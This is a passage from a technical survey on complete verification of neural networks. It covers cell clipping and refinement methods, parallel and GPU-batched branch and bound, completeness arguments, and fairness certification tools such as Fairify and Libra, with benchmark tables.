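When there are several constraints, each has its own β. The verifier uses coordinate ascent, adjusting one β at a time by the sorting method while holding the others fixed. A single pass may miss the best combination, but stopping early is safe because any non-negative values give a valid bound. On one hard ACAS Xu instance, a round of these calculations took 0.0028 seconds with a mean error of 0.00085. The commercial solver Gurobi, stopped after ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds to reach about the same accuracy.

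### Fewer cells, but not always less time

Zhou and colleagues added clipping to alpha-beta-CROWN and tested it on three benchmarks that need input splitting: ACAS Xu, lsnc (stability certificates for neural controllers) and nn4sys (networks used in computer systems). The table gives totals for each benchmark.

| Method | lsnc | ACAS Xu | nn4sys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142.3 million cells, 115 s | 7.15 million cells, 281 s | 4.44 million cells, 1,581 s |
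| Relaxed, before the cut | 92.4 million, 99 s | 3.12 million, 151 s | 2.69 million, 1,194 s |
| Relaxed, after the cut | 66.4 million, 98 s | 2.56 million, 150 s | 2.30 million, 1,166 s |
| Complete | 5.3 million, 84 s | 1.53 million, 169 s | 2.14 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping reduced the number of cells by 96% on lsnc, 79% on ACAS Xu and 52% on nn4sys, but it was the fastest method only on lsnc. Each lsnc cell took about 20 times as long to process, but there were 27 times fewer cells. On nn4sys, complete clipping took 80% longer than no clipping because each cell took almost four times as long and the number of cells only halved.

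The ACAS Xu totals depend heavily on two instances. One accounts for 5.47 million of the 7.15 million cells without clipping. Complete clipping reduced its cell count to 112,000 and its time from 19.2 to 3.6 seconds. The other timed out without clipping but took 6.9 seconds with it, which raised the number of proved instances from 138 to 139. The average time on the rest stayed at about one second. The paper describes its totals as covering proved instances only, but its instance-by-instance figures suggest that the baseline total of 281 seconds includes the 120-second timeout. Excluding the timeout, the baseline took about 160 seconds, roughly the same as complete clipping.

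The strongest results come from three harder control problems, where the verifier must prove a stability condition over a large range of states. Each problem had a three-day time limit. The cart-pole times come from the slides of the α,β-CROWN Team's *Clip and Verify*.

| Problem | No clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1,602 s | 484 s | 142 s |
| Quadrotor | Timed out | 58.2 hours, 2.63 billion cells | 21.9 hours, 1.11 billion cells |
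| Quadrotor, larger region | Timed out | Timed out | 29.1 hours, about 1.47 billion cells |

Complete clipping clearly outperformed relaxed clipping on the first quadrotor problem, needing fewer than half as many cells and slightly less time per cell. Even so, the proof required processing about 14,000 cells per second for most of a day, which is only feasible on a graphics processor that bounds many cells at once.

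The best number of neurons to clip also depends on the problem. In a separate test on lsnc, the total time fell steadily from 13.4 seconds with no neurons clipped to 7.7 seconds with all of them clipped. On a CIFAR-10 image network, clipping every unstable neuron reduced the average number of subproblems from 6,109 to 1,882 but doubled the average time from 4.2 to 8.2 seconds. Clipping only the 20 neurons per layer ranked highest by BaBSR, the neuron-splitting score described earlier, left the time almost unchanged and proved two more properties.

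For the image networks, the verifier splits neurons, and the constraints come from these splits. If a branch makes a neuron inactive, the neuron's linear lower bound must be at most zero at every input in that branch. This is again a constraint of the form g·x + h ≤ 0. These constraints build up as the search goes deeper. The table shows how many properties the verifier proved with and without clipping, and with BICCOS, a method that derives extra constraints from subproblems it has already proved.

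| Benchmark | Neuron splitting | With clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

The gains are consistent but small. On CIFAR-100, clipping without BICCOS reduced the average number of subproblems by 90%, from 1,536 to 153, but reduced the average time per proof only from 8.2 to 6.6 seconds. On a vision transformer, which contains operations other than ReLU, clipping halved the average time and raised the share of proved properties from 59% to 61%.

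### Carrying the unsafe set back through a zonotope

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, reach a similar method from a different kind of bound. They describe sets as zonotopes. A zonotope consists of all points

center + β₁g₁ + … + βₖgₖ, with every βᵢ between −1 and 1,

where the vectors gᵢ are its generators. It is the shadow of a k-dimensional cube, much as a hexagon can be the shadow of an ordinary one. A linear layer changes the center and the generators but leaves the factors βᵢ alone. A nonlinear layer scales the generators and adds new ones to cover its approximation error. The factors that describe the input therefore survive to the output, and a condition on the output becomes a condition on the input.

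In the paper's example, two inputs are β₁/√2 and β₂/√2, the first output is 1 + ½β₁ − ½β₂, and outputs of at least 1.5 are unsafe. An unsafe input must then satisfy β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1. Since both factors lie in [−1, 1], β₁ must be in [0, 1] and β₂ in [−1, 0], which leaves a quarter of the cell. In general, the condition also includes the new factors for the approximation error, and the method assumes they take the values that move the output furthest towards the unsafe set.

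For a box-shaped cell and one output condition, this amounts to relaxed clipping with a zonotope bound. The main difference is that Koller and colleagues run eight rounds of it after every split, recomputing the zonotope over the smaller cell each time. The table shows the effect on average cell counts and times, and on the share of instances solved.

| Benchmark | Cells, without → with | Time, without → with | Solved, without → with |
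|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (5 inputs) | 1,611 → 652 | 0.7 → 0.8 s | 99.5% → 99.5% |
| Aircraft taxiing (4 inputs) | 38 → 32 | 0.4 → 0.7 s | 100% → 100% |
| Lattice networks (2 inputs) | 118 → 111 | 18.7 → 36.1 s | 100% → 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,402 → 1,529 | 1.6 → 0.3 s | 80.8% → 89.2% |
| Image classification | 3.5 → 1 | 4.9 → 0.1 s | 40.0% → 81.1% |

The refinement increased the average time on all three benchmarks with few inputs. On ACAS Xu and aircraft taxiing, plain splitting was already fast. On the lattice networks, the refinement removed too few cells to make up for the time it took. It helped with the hardest ACAS Xu instances, reducing the longest time from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds. The large gain on image classification came entirely from finding more counterexamples, which rose from 54 to 128, while the number of proofs stayed at 18. Shrinking a cell towards its possibly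 unsafe inputs also gives the verifier a smaller area to search for a counterexample.

The closed formula handles each constraint separately, so with several constraints it may not give the smallest box. For instance, if x and y lie in [0, 2] and must satisfy both x + y ≤ 2 and x ≤ y, then x can be at most 1. But each constraint alone allows x = 2, so the formula leaves the box unchanged. This hardly matters in practice, at least on ACAS Xu. When Koller and colleagues computed the exact box by linear programming on 45 instances, the average number of cells fell only from 277.6 to 277.0, while the average time rose from 1 second to 823 seconds.

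### Refining with a linear program after every split

*Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced LayerSAR, a verifier that computes the exact box. LayerSAR splits neurons and keeps a growing list of linear constraints for each branch, from the splits and the failed output bounds. After a split, it solves two linear programs per input, one for each end of that input's range.

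In an example of LayerSAR, the inputs x and y lie in [0, 1], the neurons are s₁ = ReLU(3x − 2y) and s₂ = ReLU(s₁ + 1), and the property to prove is −s₂ ≤ 0. The first pass bounds −s₂ above by −3x + 2y − 1, which reaches 1. This bound is positive only where 2y − 3x > 1, so only those points remain open. LayerSAR then splits the first neuron. The active branch requires 3x − 2y > 0, which contradicts this constraint, so it is empty and needs no further bounding. In the inactive branch, the open points fit in the box [0, 0.34] × [0.5, 1], and one more pass proves the property there. The closed formula gives the same box without a linear program, since only one constraint matters.

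LayerSAR always splits a neuron in the earliest layer that still has unstable ones. The network is linear before that layer, so the neuron's input is an exact linear function of the network's inputs and the split introduces no error. Each split permanently stabilizes at least one neuron, so if d neurons are unstable at the start, the search never goes more than d levels deep.

Yin and colleagues tested the refinement on four properties of all 45 ACAS Xu networks. Refining every input took 1.16 million iterations and 188 seconds. Refining only one of the five inputs took 1.48 billion iterations and about five days, and without any refinement LayerSAR failed on most properties. These differences are far larger than those for Clip-and-Verify, but LayerSAR never cuts a box directly and relies on refinement to make its boxes smaller, so the test removes a core part of the method.

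On the same 180 problems, Neurify took 21,443 seconds and timed out on five. The gap was widest on the 45 false properties, where LayerSAR took 19 seconds and Neurify took 12,540. Yin and colleagues attribute much of this speed to a check after each refinement, in which LayerSAR runs the network at two opposite corners and the midpoint of the shrunken box.

### Why shrinking a cell is sound

All three methods discard a point only when a valid bound already proves the property there. A counterexample has f(x) ≤ 0, and the linear bound a·x + c lies below f, so the bound is also at most zero and the counterexample stays in the cell. The new box may contain some points that are already proved, which wastes effort but doesn't affect correctness. Rounding must go outwards so that no unproved points are lost. In the LayerSAR example, the exact upper limit on x is ⅓, so rounding to 0.34 is safe,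 but rounding to 0.33 would discard unproved points.

Bounds computed after clipping apply only to the points that remain. They are enough to prove a property, because it has already been proved for the discarded points, but they do not give the network's output range over the original cell. A verifier that estimates output ranges therefore cannot simply discard inputs this way.

If a classifier must score the correct class above two rivals, an input that violates either condition is a counterexample, so the verifier may discard only points where it has proved both. Zhou and colleagues write in *Clip-and-Verify* that they collect the linear bounds for all such conditions and apply them together. Taken literally, this would be unsound. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are the correct class's margins over the two rivals, with f₁ ≥ x − 0.5 and f₂ ≥ 0.5 − x on [0, 1]. Applying both constraints leaves only x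 = 0.5, which discards x = 0.2 even though f₁ could be negative there. Applying the constraints together is correct when an input is unsafe only if it violates every condition, which is how Koller and colleagues define their unsafe sets. The description in *Clip-and-Verify* may just be imprecise, since a verifier can avoid the problem by verifying each rival class separately.

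## Refining cells in parallel

A verifier can bound two cells at the same time because the lower bound on f over a cell depends only on the network and the limits of that cell. If one processor finds a counterexample, all the others can stop.

If each cut depends only on the cell being cut, a parallel verifier also ends with the same partition as a sequential one. It computes the same bounds in less time. The time saved depends on the shape of the search tree, because the verifier cannot start on a cell until it has failed to settle the parent. The table compares two trees that both end with 1,024 cells after 2,047 bounds. In the balanced tree, every final cell takes ten cuts to reach. In the lopsided tree, the verifier settles one half after each cut and leaves the other open. Each bound takes one time step.

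| Tree | Levels | 1 processor | 2 processors | 1,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 11 | 2,047 steps | 1,024 steps | 12 steps |
| Lopsided | 1,024 | 2,047 steps | 1,024 steps | 1,024 steps |

For the lopsided tree, every processor after the second is useless. Real search trees fall somewhere in between.

When Wang and colleagues spread ReluVal's cells over the threads of a 16-core server, a few threads often kept refining deep parts of the tree while most of the others stood idle. Starting a new thread for every cell would have added too much scheduling overhead, and the depth of the tree below a cell is hard to predict. They therefore wrote a routine that looks for the parts of the tree likely to be deep and redistributes them among the other threads. *A Parallel Optimization Method for Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also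 attributes the limited efficiency of parallel verification to uneven running times.

### Split-and-Conquer

Wu and colleagues handle uneven cells with time limits. Their algorithm, Split-and-Conquer, runs on top of Marabou, a complete solver that uses the same procedure as Reluplex. It works as follows:

1. Cut the domain into N₀ cells and put them all on a shared queue, each with a time limit T₀.
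2. Whenever a worker (one processor core, for instance) is free, it takes the next cell from the queue and runs the solver on it.
3. If the solver finds a counterexample, report it and stop all workers.
4. If the solver proves the property in the cell, the cell is settled.
5. If the time limit runs out first, cut the cell into N pieces and put them on the queue with a limit F times as long.
6. When the queue is empty and no worker is still busy, the property holds.

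Each worker runs Marabou, which splits neurons inside the cell until it reaches a verdict or runs out of time. This takes much more computation than a single bound. The time limit grows with repeated time-outs to ensure that the process ends, because Marabou can settle any cell in finite time and the limit eventually exceeds that time.

In their main tests, Wu and colleagues set N₀ to the number of processors, N to 4 and F to 1.5. They set the first time limit, T₀, to one second for every ten neurons, so it was 30 seconds for a network with 300 neurons. A shorter T₀, a smaller F or a larger N makes the algorithm cut more. If T₀ is infinite, the algorithm never cuts again after the first step, so it can't correct an uneven first cut.

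Here is a made-up run with four workers and these settings:

| Start | Limit | Time the four cells need | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 s | 10 s, 20 s, 25 s, more than 30 s | Three proofs, one time-out |
| 30 s | 45 s | 15 s, 20 s, 40 s, more than 45 s | Three proofs, one time-out |
| 75 s | 67.5 s | 10 s, 20 s, 30 s, 50 s | Four proofs |

The run takes 125 seconds with four workers. A single worker would need 315 seconds for the same 12 solver calls, so the parallel run is about 2.5 times faster. The four workers spend 37% of their time idle, waiting for the hardest cell in each round to finish.

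### How much work the time-outs waste

A call that times out settles nothing, but Wu and colleagues prove that such calls are a minority. Suppose the property holds and t calls time out during the run. The algorithm starts with N₀ calls, and each time-out adds N more, so there are N₀ + Nt calls in total. The share that time out is

t/(N₀ + Nt) < 1/N.

In the run above, 2 of the 12 calls timed out, which is below the limit of one quarter. The published theorem requires N to be at most N₀, but the counting argument works for any N₀ of at least 1. The argument applies only to unsatisfiable queries, which have no counterexample, because finding a counterexample ends the run while cells are still waiting. If three calls time out and the fourth finds a counterexample, three quarters of the calls have timed out.

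The theorem bounds the share of calls that time out, but not the share of computing time they use. A call that times out uses its whole time limit, while a successful call may take a second. With N₀ = N = 4 and 100 time-outs, 304 of the 404 calls succeed. If each success takes 1 second and each time-out takes at least 30, the time-outs use more than 90% of the computing time.

The growing limits do put a ceiling on the waste along any one branch of the tree. If a cell's ancestors timed out k times, those calls took

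T₀ + T₀F + … + T₀Fᵏ⁻¹ = T₀(Fᵏ − 1)/(F − 1)

seconds. The cell's own limit is T₀Fᵏ, so with F = 1.5 the failed calls above it took less than twice that limit. The waste is worst when the cell then needs only a small part of its limit.

### Balanced cuts

With several workers, a good split should divide the difficulty evenly as well as reduce it. Wu and colleagues compare a split whose halves take 10 and 300 seconds with one whose halves take 150 and 160. Both need 310 seconds of computing, but two workers finish the first after 300 seconds and the second after 160.

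A neuron's polarity, (l + u)/(u − l) for an input range of [l, u], roughly indicates how balanced its two branches are in difficulty. A range of [−2, 2] has polarity 0, and the two branches will probably be about equally hard. A range of [−1, 9] has polarity 0.8, and the inactive branch will probably be much easier than the active one.

Some networks have many lopsided neurons, so Wu and colleagues try to remove them before the main search. The solver assumes that an unstable neuron is in the state with the smaller range and has 2 seconds to rule out a counterexample there. If it succeeds, any counterexample must have the neuron in the other state, so the solver can fix it there for the rest of the search. The workers can test many neurons at once. Across 680 problems, this raised the number of proofs from 458 to 463 but slowed down the easy problems.

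### From eight cores to a thousand workers

Wu and colleagues compared Split-and-Conquer on eight cores with ordinary Marabou on one. For the 42 networks that satisfy ACAS Xu property 3, splitting inputs on eight cores reduced the total time from 18,254 to 4,900 seconds, a speed-up of 3.7. For the 42 that satisfy property 4, the total fell from 6,689 to 1,468 seconds, a speed-up of 4.6. Extra cores did not make up for a poor splitting method on the image networks, where input splitting on eight cores proved fewer properties than ordinary Marabou did on one.

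They then moved the algorithm to a cloud service, where each call to the solver is a separate task and a task that times out returns new tasks for the pieces. They chose five ACAS Xu queries that have no counterexample and were among the hardest that four cores could finish in under two hours. They used 4 to 1,000 workers, set the first time limit to 5 seconds, and raised N from 4 to 16 as the number of workers grew.

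The running time fell at a steady rate as the number of workers rose to more than a hundred. It levelled off only when the whole run took a few minutes at most. With 4 to 16 workers, the cloud version was about as fast as the single-machine version, so distributing the tasks added little overhead.

The time limits probably explain part of the levelling off. If a cell's ancestors timed out six times, those calls took 5 + 7.5 + 11.25 + … seconds, 104 in total, and had to run one after another however many workers were free. Easier queries would therefore stop benefiting from extra workers sooner than these five.

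### Thousands of cells in one batch

A graphics processor, or GPU, performs the same operation on thousands of numbers at once. Bounding a single ACAS Xu cell uses only part of that capacity, since most of the network's weight matrices are just 50 by 50. But computing linear bounds takes the same sequence of matrix multiplications for every cell, with different numbers, so the verifier can stack many cells together and bound them all in one pass.

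For input splitting, alpha-beta-CROWN runs the usual branch-and-bound loop in batches. According to Li and colleagues, each round takes up to B cells from the top of the stack of open cells, bounds them in one pass, splits each unproved cell in half, and puts both halves on the stack. They report that a GPU can process tens of thousands of cells at once. The ACAS Xu settings that MathWorks lists for alpha-beta-CROWN use a batch size of 1,000.

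A single batch can also cover many neurons in many cells. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes a verifier that takes the 100 to 1,600 subproblems with the lowest bounds and splits each in two. It then bounds all neurons of a layer in all the new subproblems together, running up to 45,000 bound computations at once.

In this design, no cell can hold up a worker for long, because each gets a single pass and then either is discarded or goes back on the stack as two halves. Uneven difficulty instead leaves some batches partly empty. The first batch has only one open cell, the second at most two, and the third at most four. With B = 1,024, the first ten batches hold at most 1,023 cells in total, about a tenth of their capacity.

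*Fast and Complete* suggests growing the tree by several levels at once to fill the batch. Ten levels of cuts turn the first cell into 1,024 cells, which the GPU can bound in one pass without first running ten nearly empty passes. But the verifier makes those cuts without computing bounds in between, so a quarter of the domain that it could have proved as one cell would become 256 cells.

Larger batches eventually stop helping. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) measured this in a neighbouring field, where branch and bound is used to fit regression models with few variables. Running time fell sharply as the batch grew, then levelled off at about 1,000 subproblems for linear regression and about 33,000 for logistic regression. Very large batches are hard to fill from the open subproblems, and the GPU is already fully occupied. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network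 Certification* (2025) reports no significant advantage from batching on easy problems that need few splits, while memory is the limit on hard ones.

### Memory per cell

The memory a batch needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) measured this for a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons. Peak memory was 212 megabytes for a batch of 512 cells and 1,537 megabytes for a batch of 4,096. Each additional cell therefore needed about 0.37 megabytes, so a GPU with 48 gigabytes would have room for very roughly 130,000 cells.

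The network's weights take up only 1.5 megabytes of this. Almost all the rest goes to the slopes α of the lower lines, which the verifier adjusts separately for each subproblem to tighten its bounds. Each layer also has many sets of α values, because they depend on which neuron or output the verifier is bounding. auto_LiRPA, the library that computes alpha-beta-CROWN's bounds, can save memory by sharing one set of α values among all the neurons in a layer while it optimises their bounds, which makes the bounds slightly looser (*Bound Options*, auto_LiRPA documentation).

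### Why fast, loose bounds can win

A verifier's running time is roughly the number of cells multiplied by the time per cell. A tighter bound that takes ten times as long is worthwhile only if it reduces the number of cells more than tenfold. GPUs shifted this balance towards fast bounds, because matrix multiplications are much easier to run in large batches than linear-programming solvers.

*Fast and Complete* shows the effect on a classifier of small colour images. Its GPU method and BaBSR, which bounds each subproblem by linear programming, used the same rule for choosing which neuron to split. Each problem had a one-hour limit.

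| Problems | Linear programming: time | Branches | Timed out | GPU bounds: time | Branches | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 522.5 s | 585 | 0% | 11.9 s | 2,589 | 0% |
| Medium | 1,335 s | 1,471 | 0% | 42.0 s | 9,233 | 0% |
| Hard | 2,875 s | 1,843 | 35.2% | 634 s | 96,755 | 13.0% |

On the easy problems, the GPU method needed 4.4 times as many branches but processed each one almost 200 times faster, so it was 44 times faster overall. The averages for the hard problems understate the difference because the slower method hit the time limit more often.

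When the verifier splits neurons, the fast bounding method in *Fast and Complete* makes each split neuron linear but otherwise ignores the condition that the split imposes. It may therefore miss that two splits contradict each other and keep open a branch that contains no inputs. To remain complete, the verifier falls back on linear programming when the list of open subproblems gets too long. Input splitting doesn't have this problem, because every cell is a box that contains inputs.

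On slower hardware, tight bounds can be the better choice. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) ran its tests on a single CPU core, where its methods took longer per subproblem but needed far fewer subproblems. An intermediate amount of computation per bound can also be fastest. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021), increasing the number of optimisation steps per bound from 100 to 600 reduced the average time on two of three networks, but with 1,650 steps the extra computation took more time than it saved. Complete clipping involves the same trade-off between time per subproblem and number of subproblems.

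### A few hard cells at the end

Suppose 10,000 cells take 1 second each and one more takes 300 seconds. That is 10,300 seconds of work, so 1,000 workers would ideally finish in about 10 seconds. But if only one worker can handle the hard cell, the run lasts at least 300 seconds, and the speed-up is at most about 34 instead of 1,000.

The starting order also affects the total time. Ten workers need about 1,030 seconds if one of them starts with the hard cell, and about 1,300 if that cell comes last. Since the hard cell is not known in advance, time limits are a practical substitute for choosing the order. After 30 seconds, Split-and-Conquer would cut the hard cell into four and distribute the pieces among the workers.

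*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) takes a simpler approach. It creates subproblems of roughly equal difficulty, solves them in parallel and waits for all of them to finish. This avoids having to coordinate subproblems of very different sizes, but it allows only limited parallelism.

When a property is false, the speed-up can be larger than the number of workers. Suppose the first half of the domain takes 1,000 seconds to prove, and a counterexample in the second half takes 1 second to find. A single worker that starts with the first half needs 1,001 seconds, while two workers, one on each half, need 1 second. Average speed-ups that mix true and false properties can therefore be misleading.

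It is also easy to confuse the effects of a better algorithm with those of more parallel hardware. To separate them, *FocusBranch* (2026), which verifies image classifiers against changes to a few pixels, repeats part of its comparison with a rival method on one GPU, with one worker and a batch size of 1. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found a similar problem in their early tests. Two GPUs seemed to have a 27-fold advantage over one, but the two versions had different settings and processed different amounts of work.

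### Passing on what a failed attempt found

Independent workers may prove the same fact repeatedly. While Marabou searches a cell, it finds conflicts, which are combinations of neuron states that it has proved contain no counterexample. For example, if one neuron computes x − 0.8 and another computes 0.5 − x, they can never both be active. Once a branch makes the first neuron active, the solver can set the second to inactive without splitting it.

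Ordinary Split-and-Conquer discards all conflicts when a call times out, so the solver has to find them again in each piece. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* passes them on to the pieces instead. This is sound because each piece lies inside the original cell. If no input in the cell both has a certain combination of neuron states and violates the property, then no input in a piece does either. At every step of the search, a separate logic solver compares the current neuron states with the inherited conflicts and either closes the branch or works out which other states must follow.

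The test used queries from the training of a stability certificate for a spacecraft docking controller with four inputs. Of 680 queries, 189 needed no input splitting, so there was nothing to pass on. Each of the other 491 had 20 minutes in total, with an initial time limit of 5 seconds that grew by half after each split.

| Method | Average time | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts discarded | 84.1 s | 489 of 491 |
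| Conflicts inherited | 43.9 s | 491 of 491 |

Inheritance made verification 1.92 times faster on average. The two time-outs can account for only about 5 of the 40 seconds saved per query. The verifier recorded an average of 7.9 conflicts per query, and inherited conflicts closed a branch or fixed a neuron an average of only 1.7 times, so the gain is large for so little reuse. All the queries came from one training run, so other networks may benefit more or less.

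This kind of reuse works well with a pool of workers, because a cell's list of conflicts can go through the queue with its pieces. Sharing conflicts between neighbouring cells is harder, because a conflict found in one cell may not hold in the other. For example, a neuron that computes x − 0.6 is never active on the cell where x lies in [0, 0.5], but it can be active on the cell where x lies in [0.5, 1].

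Neuron splitting is more flexible here because the splits are themselves neuron states, so a conflict can include them as conditions and remain valid for the whole domain. The verifier in *Harnessing Neuron Stability* pools the conflicts from all its subproblems, but only after every subproblem has finished. *PICID* (2025) keeps its workers separate and gives each subproblem its own logic solver. Each worker records its part of the proof, and the program joins the parts at the end.

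### Splitting the network instead of the domain

All the methods so far give each processor a different part of the search and a full copy of the network. This fails if the network does not fit in one GPU's memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the network itself, using two techniques adapted from the training of large AI models.

Tensor parallelism divides the calculations within a layer. With two GPUs, each stores the weights for half of the neurons in a layer and the matching half of the next layer's weights. Each GPU computes its share of the next layer's sums, and the GPUs then add their results. On a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, the hidden layer's weights take up about 4 gigabytes. Tensor parallelism reduced the peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes.

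In deeper networks, this makes the bounds looser. A linear relaxation needs the range of every neuron, and computing tight ranges would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bound propagation for those ranges instead. They compared the results with those from a single GPU on three digit classifiers:

| Network | Largest change in the lower bounds |
|---|---|
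| 2 layers of 256 neurons | 0.00000006 |
| 4 layers of 256 neurons | 5.64 |
| 6 layers of 256 neurons | 792 |

The bounds remained sound in every case, but a lower bound that is off by hundreds is unlikely to prove anything.

The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage. Each GPU stores half of every weight matrix, fetches the other half just before computing the layer, and deletes that half straight afterwards. The calculation does not change, so the bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from one GPU. On networks with layers of at least 4,096 neurons, this lowered peak memory by 34% to 39%.

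Neither figure applies to branch and bound. On the six-layer digit classifier, with a batch size of 4,096, fully sharded data parallelism used 1,541 megabytes on each of two GPUs, compared with 1,537 on a single GPU. Sharding divides the weights between the GPUs, but the α values take up most of the memory, and each GPU holds a full set of them. Vorobyov and Ilyushin say the next step is to divide the α values too.

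Dividing the network this way does not speed up the search either, since both GPUs work through the same subproblems. It is rarely necessary for networks with few inputs. The 13,000 parameters of an ACAS Xu network, for example, take up about 50 kilobytes, so every GPU can hold a full copy and refine its own cells.

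## What a finished or unfinished partition proves

A partition proves the property on the whole domain only if the verifier has proved it in every cell and the cells together cover the domain. One real counterexample refutes the property, whatever the verifier has proved elsewhere. If the search stops with neither result, the proofs for the finished cells still hold.

Bisection covers the domain automatically, as long as both halves use the same rounded midpoint. A verifier that lays out its cells in advance has to make sure they leave no gaps. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) checks classifiers that use personal data, and one of its cells contains ages 80 to 89. If the next cell starts at 90, the two cover every whole-number age but miss 89.5. This gap is harmless for census records, but it would be unsound for a controller with continuous inputs.

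### When input splitting must finish

Let m be the lowest value of f over the domain, and suppose that m is above zero. The verifier uses interval bound propagation and always halves the longest side of a cell. It then finishes for the following reasons:

1. Every cell's margin is at least m, because the cell is part of the domain.
2. The bounding error in a cell with longest side w is at most L·w, where L is the constant in the earlier convergence guarantee.
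3. The verifier therefore proves the property in any cell with w < m/L.
4. If every side of the domain has length W, each side needs at most k halvings, where k is the smallest whole number with W/2ᵏ < m/L.
5. With d inputs, no cell is more than dk cuts deep, so there are at most 2^(dk) final cells.

For five inputs with W = 1, L = 8 and m = 0.1, k is 7 and the limit is 2³⁵, or about 34 billion cells. An adaptive verifier usually needs far fewer, but the argument proves only that the number is finite. This guarantee also depends on the cutting rule, and it fails if the rule cuts the same input forever, as the slope rule can in an earlier example.

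If m is below zero, f is negative throughout a small region around its lowest point. The cell containing that point stays open and keeps shrinking until it lies entirely inside the region, and its midpoint is then a counterexample. A verifier that processes the oldest open cell first always reaches such a cell.

The remaining case is a minimum of exactly zero. Let x lie in [0, 1] and let

f = ReLU(x − ⅓) + ReLU(⅓ − x),

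which is the distance from x to ⅓. The property f > 0 fails only at x = ⅓. Repeated halving produces midpoints such as ½, ¼ and ⅜, whose denominators are all powers of two, so the verifier never tries ⅓. No sound bound can rise above zero in the cell that contains ⅓ either. After 20 cuts that cell is about a millionth wide, and the search is still running.

### Why neuron splitting is complete

Neuron splitting settles the same example with one split. If the first neuron is active, then x is at least ⅓, so the second neuron outputs zero and f = x − ⅓. A linear program finds that f has a minimum of zero at x = ⅓, which is the counterexample.

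In general, the search ends after finitely many splits, whatever the margin, because the ReLUs have finitely many combinations of states. This argument requires the verifier to solve the final linear problems exactly, including the conditions that the splits impose. It also requires a piecewise-linear network, so it does not extend to tanh.

"Complete" has a second meaning in *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), which calls a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. A program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" whenever it finds none meets that definition without proving anything.

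### Tolerances and minimum cell sizes

Many verifiers set a minimum cell width so that splitting eventually stops, as specification-guided bisection does with its tolerance ε. An "unknown" result at that width is informative because the bounding error in the cell is at most L·ε. If the bound is still not above zero, the margin is therefore at most L·ε. With L = 8 and ε = 0.001, some input in the cell has an output of at most 0.008, so the property either fails there or comes close to failing. We can't conclude this about a large cell that is still open when time runs out, because its bound may just be loose.

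The tolerance can also apply to the output, so that the verifier accepts a proof of f > −δ in place of f > 0. Once a cell's longest side is below δ/L, the computed output range is narrower than δ. If the range's lower end is above −δ, the verifier accepts the cell. Otherwise the upper end is below zero, and every input in the cell is a counterexample. The search therefore always ends, even if the true minimum is zero, but a successful proof allows outputs between −δ and zero. Running the same test on f − δ gives a full proof of f > 0, but its counterexamples are only guaranteed to have outputs below δ.

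### What survives a timeout: Fairify

Fairify tests whether a classifier gives the same result to any two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race, sex or age. It cuts wide attribute ranges into pieces, combines the pieces into as many as 16,000 cells and shuffles them. In each cell, it removes the neurons it can prove are always inactive, then passes the smaller network to Z3, a general-purpose logic solver. Biswas and Rajan allowed the solver 100 seconds per attempt and 30 minutes per network.

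They tested 25 networks trained on bank marketing, credit and census data. Fairify reached a verdict on 19, and all 19 were violations, so it did not prove a single network fair on its whole domain. Its results for individual cells contain much more information:

| Network | Cells | Proved fair | Counterexample found | Undecided or not reached | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, BM5 | 510 | 394 | 114 | 2 | 99.61% |
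| German credit, GC3 | 201 | 6 | 195 | 0 | 100% |
| German credit, GC4 | 201 | 199 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Adult census, AC9 | 16,000 | 342 | 399 | 15,259 | 4.63% |

Coverage here is the share of cells with either verdict. Both credit networks had 100% coverage, yet Fairify proved 99% of the cells fair on one and only 3% on the other. Over all 25 networks, coverage ranged from 0% to 100%, and on the census networks it never exceeded 5%.

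If the solver fails on a cell, Fairify also removes neurons that were never active in 1,000 simulated runs and seem unlikely to become active. A proof obtained this way holds for the reduced network but not necessarily for the original. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the reduced network instead.

### Libra: the share of the domain analysed

Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, measure coverage by volume. Their tool, Libra, tests a similar fairness property and never cuts the sensitive input, so every cell contains that input's full range. It handles each cell in one of four ways:

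- If only one class is possible in the cell, the cell is fair.
- If the cell has at most U unstable neurons, a slower analysis works backwards from each class to find the inputs that receive it.
- If the cell has more unstable neurons but is already at the minimum width, Libra sets it aside.
- Otherwise, Libra cuts the cell in half.

Urban and colleagues illustrate this with a small credit network whose inputs are the amount requested and the applicant's age, both scaled to [0, 1]. With U = 2 and a minimum width of 0.25, Libra proves that age makes no difference for amounts below 0.54. It finds bias between 0.54 and 0.75 and sets aside everything above 0.75. The domain is therefore 54% fair, 21% biased and 25% unknown. Coverage is 75%, and Libra's guarantee applies only to that analysed part.

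A smaller minimum width raises coverage but usually increases running time. The table shows results for a network trained on Japanese credit data, with U = 4. DeepPoly is a linear relaxation method.

| Minimum width | Plain intervals | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|
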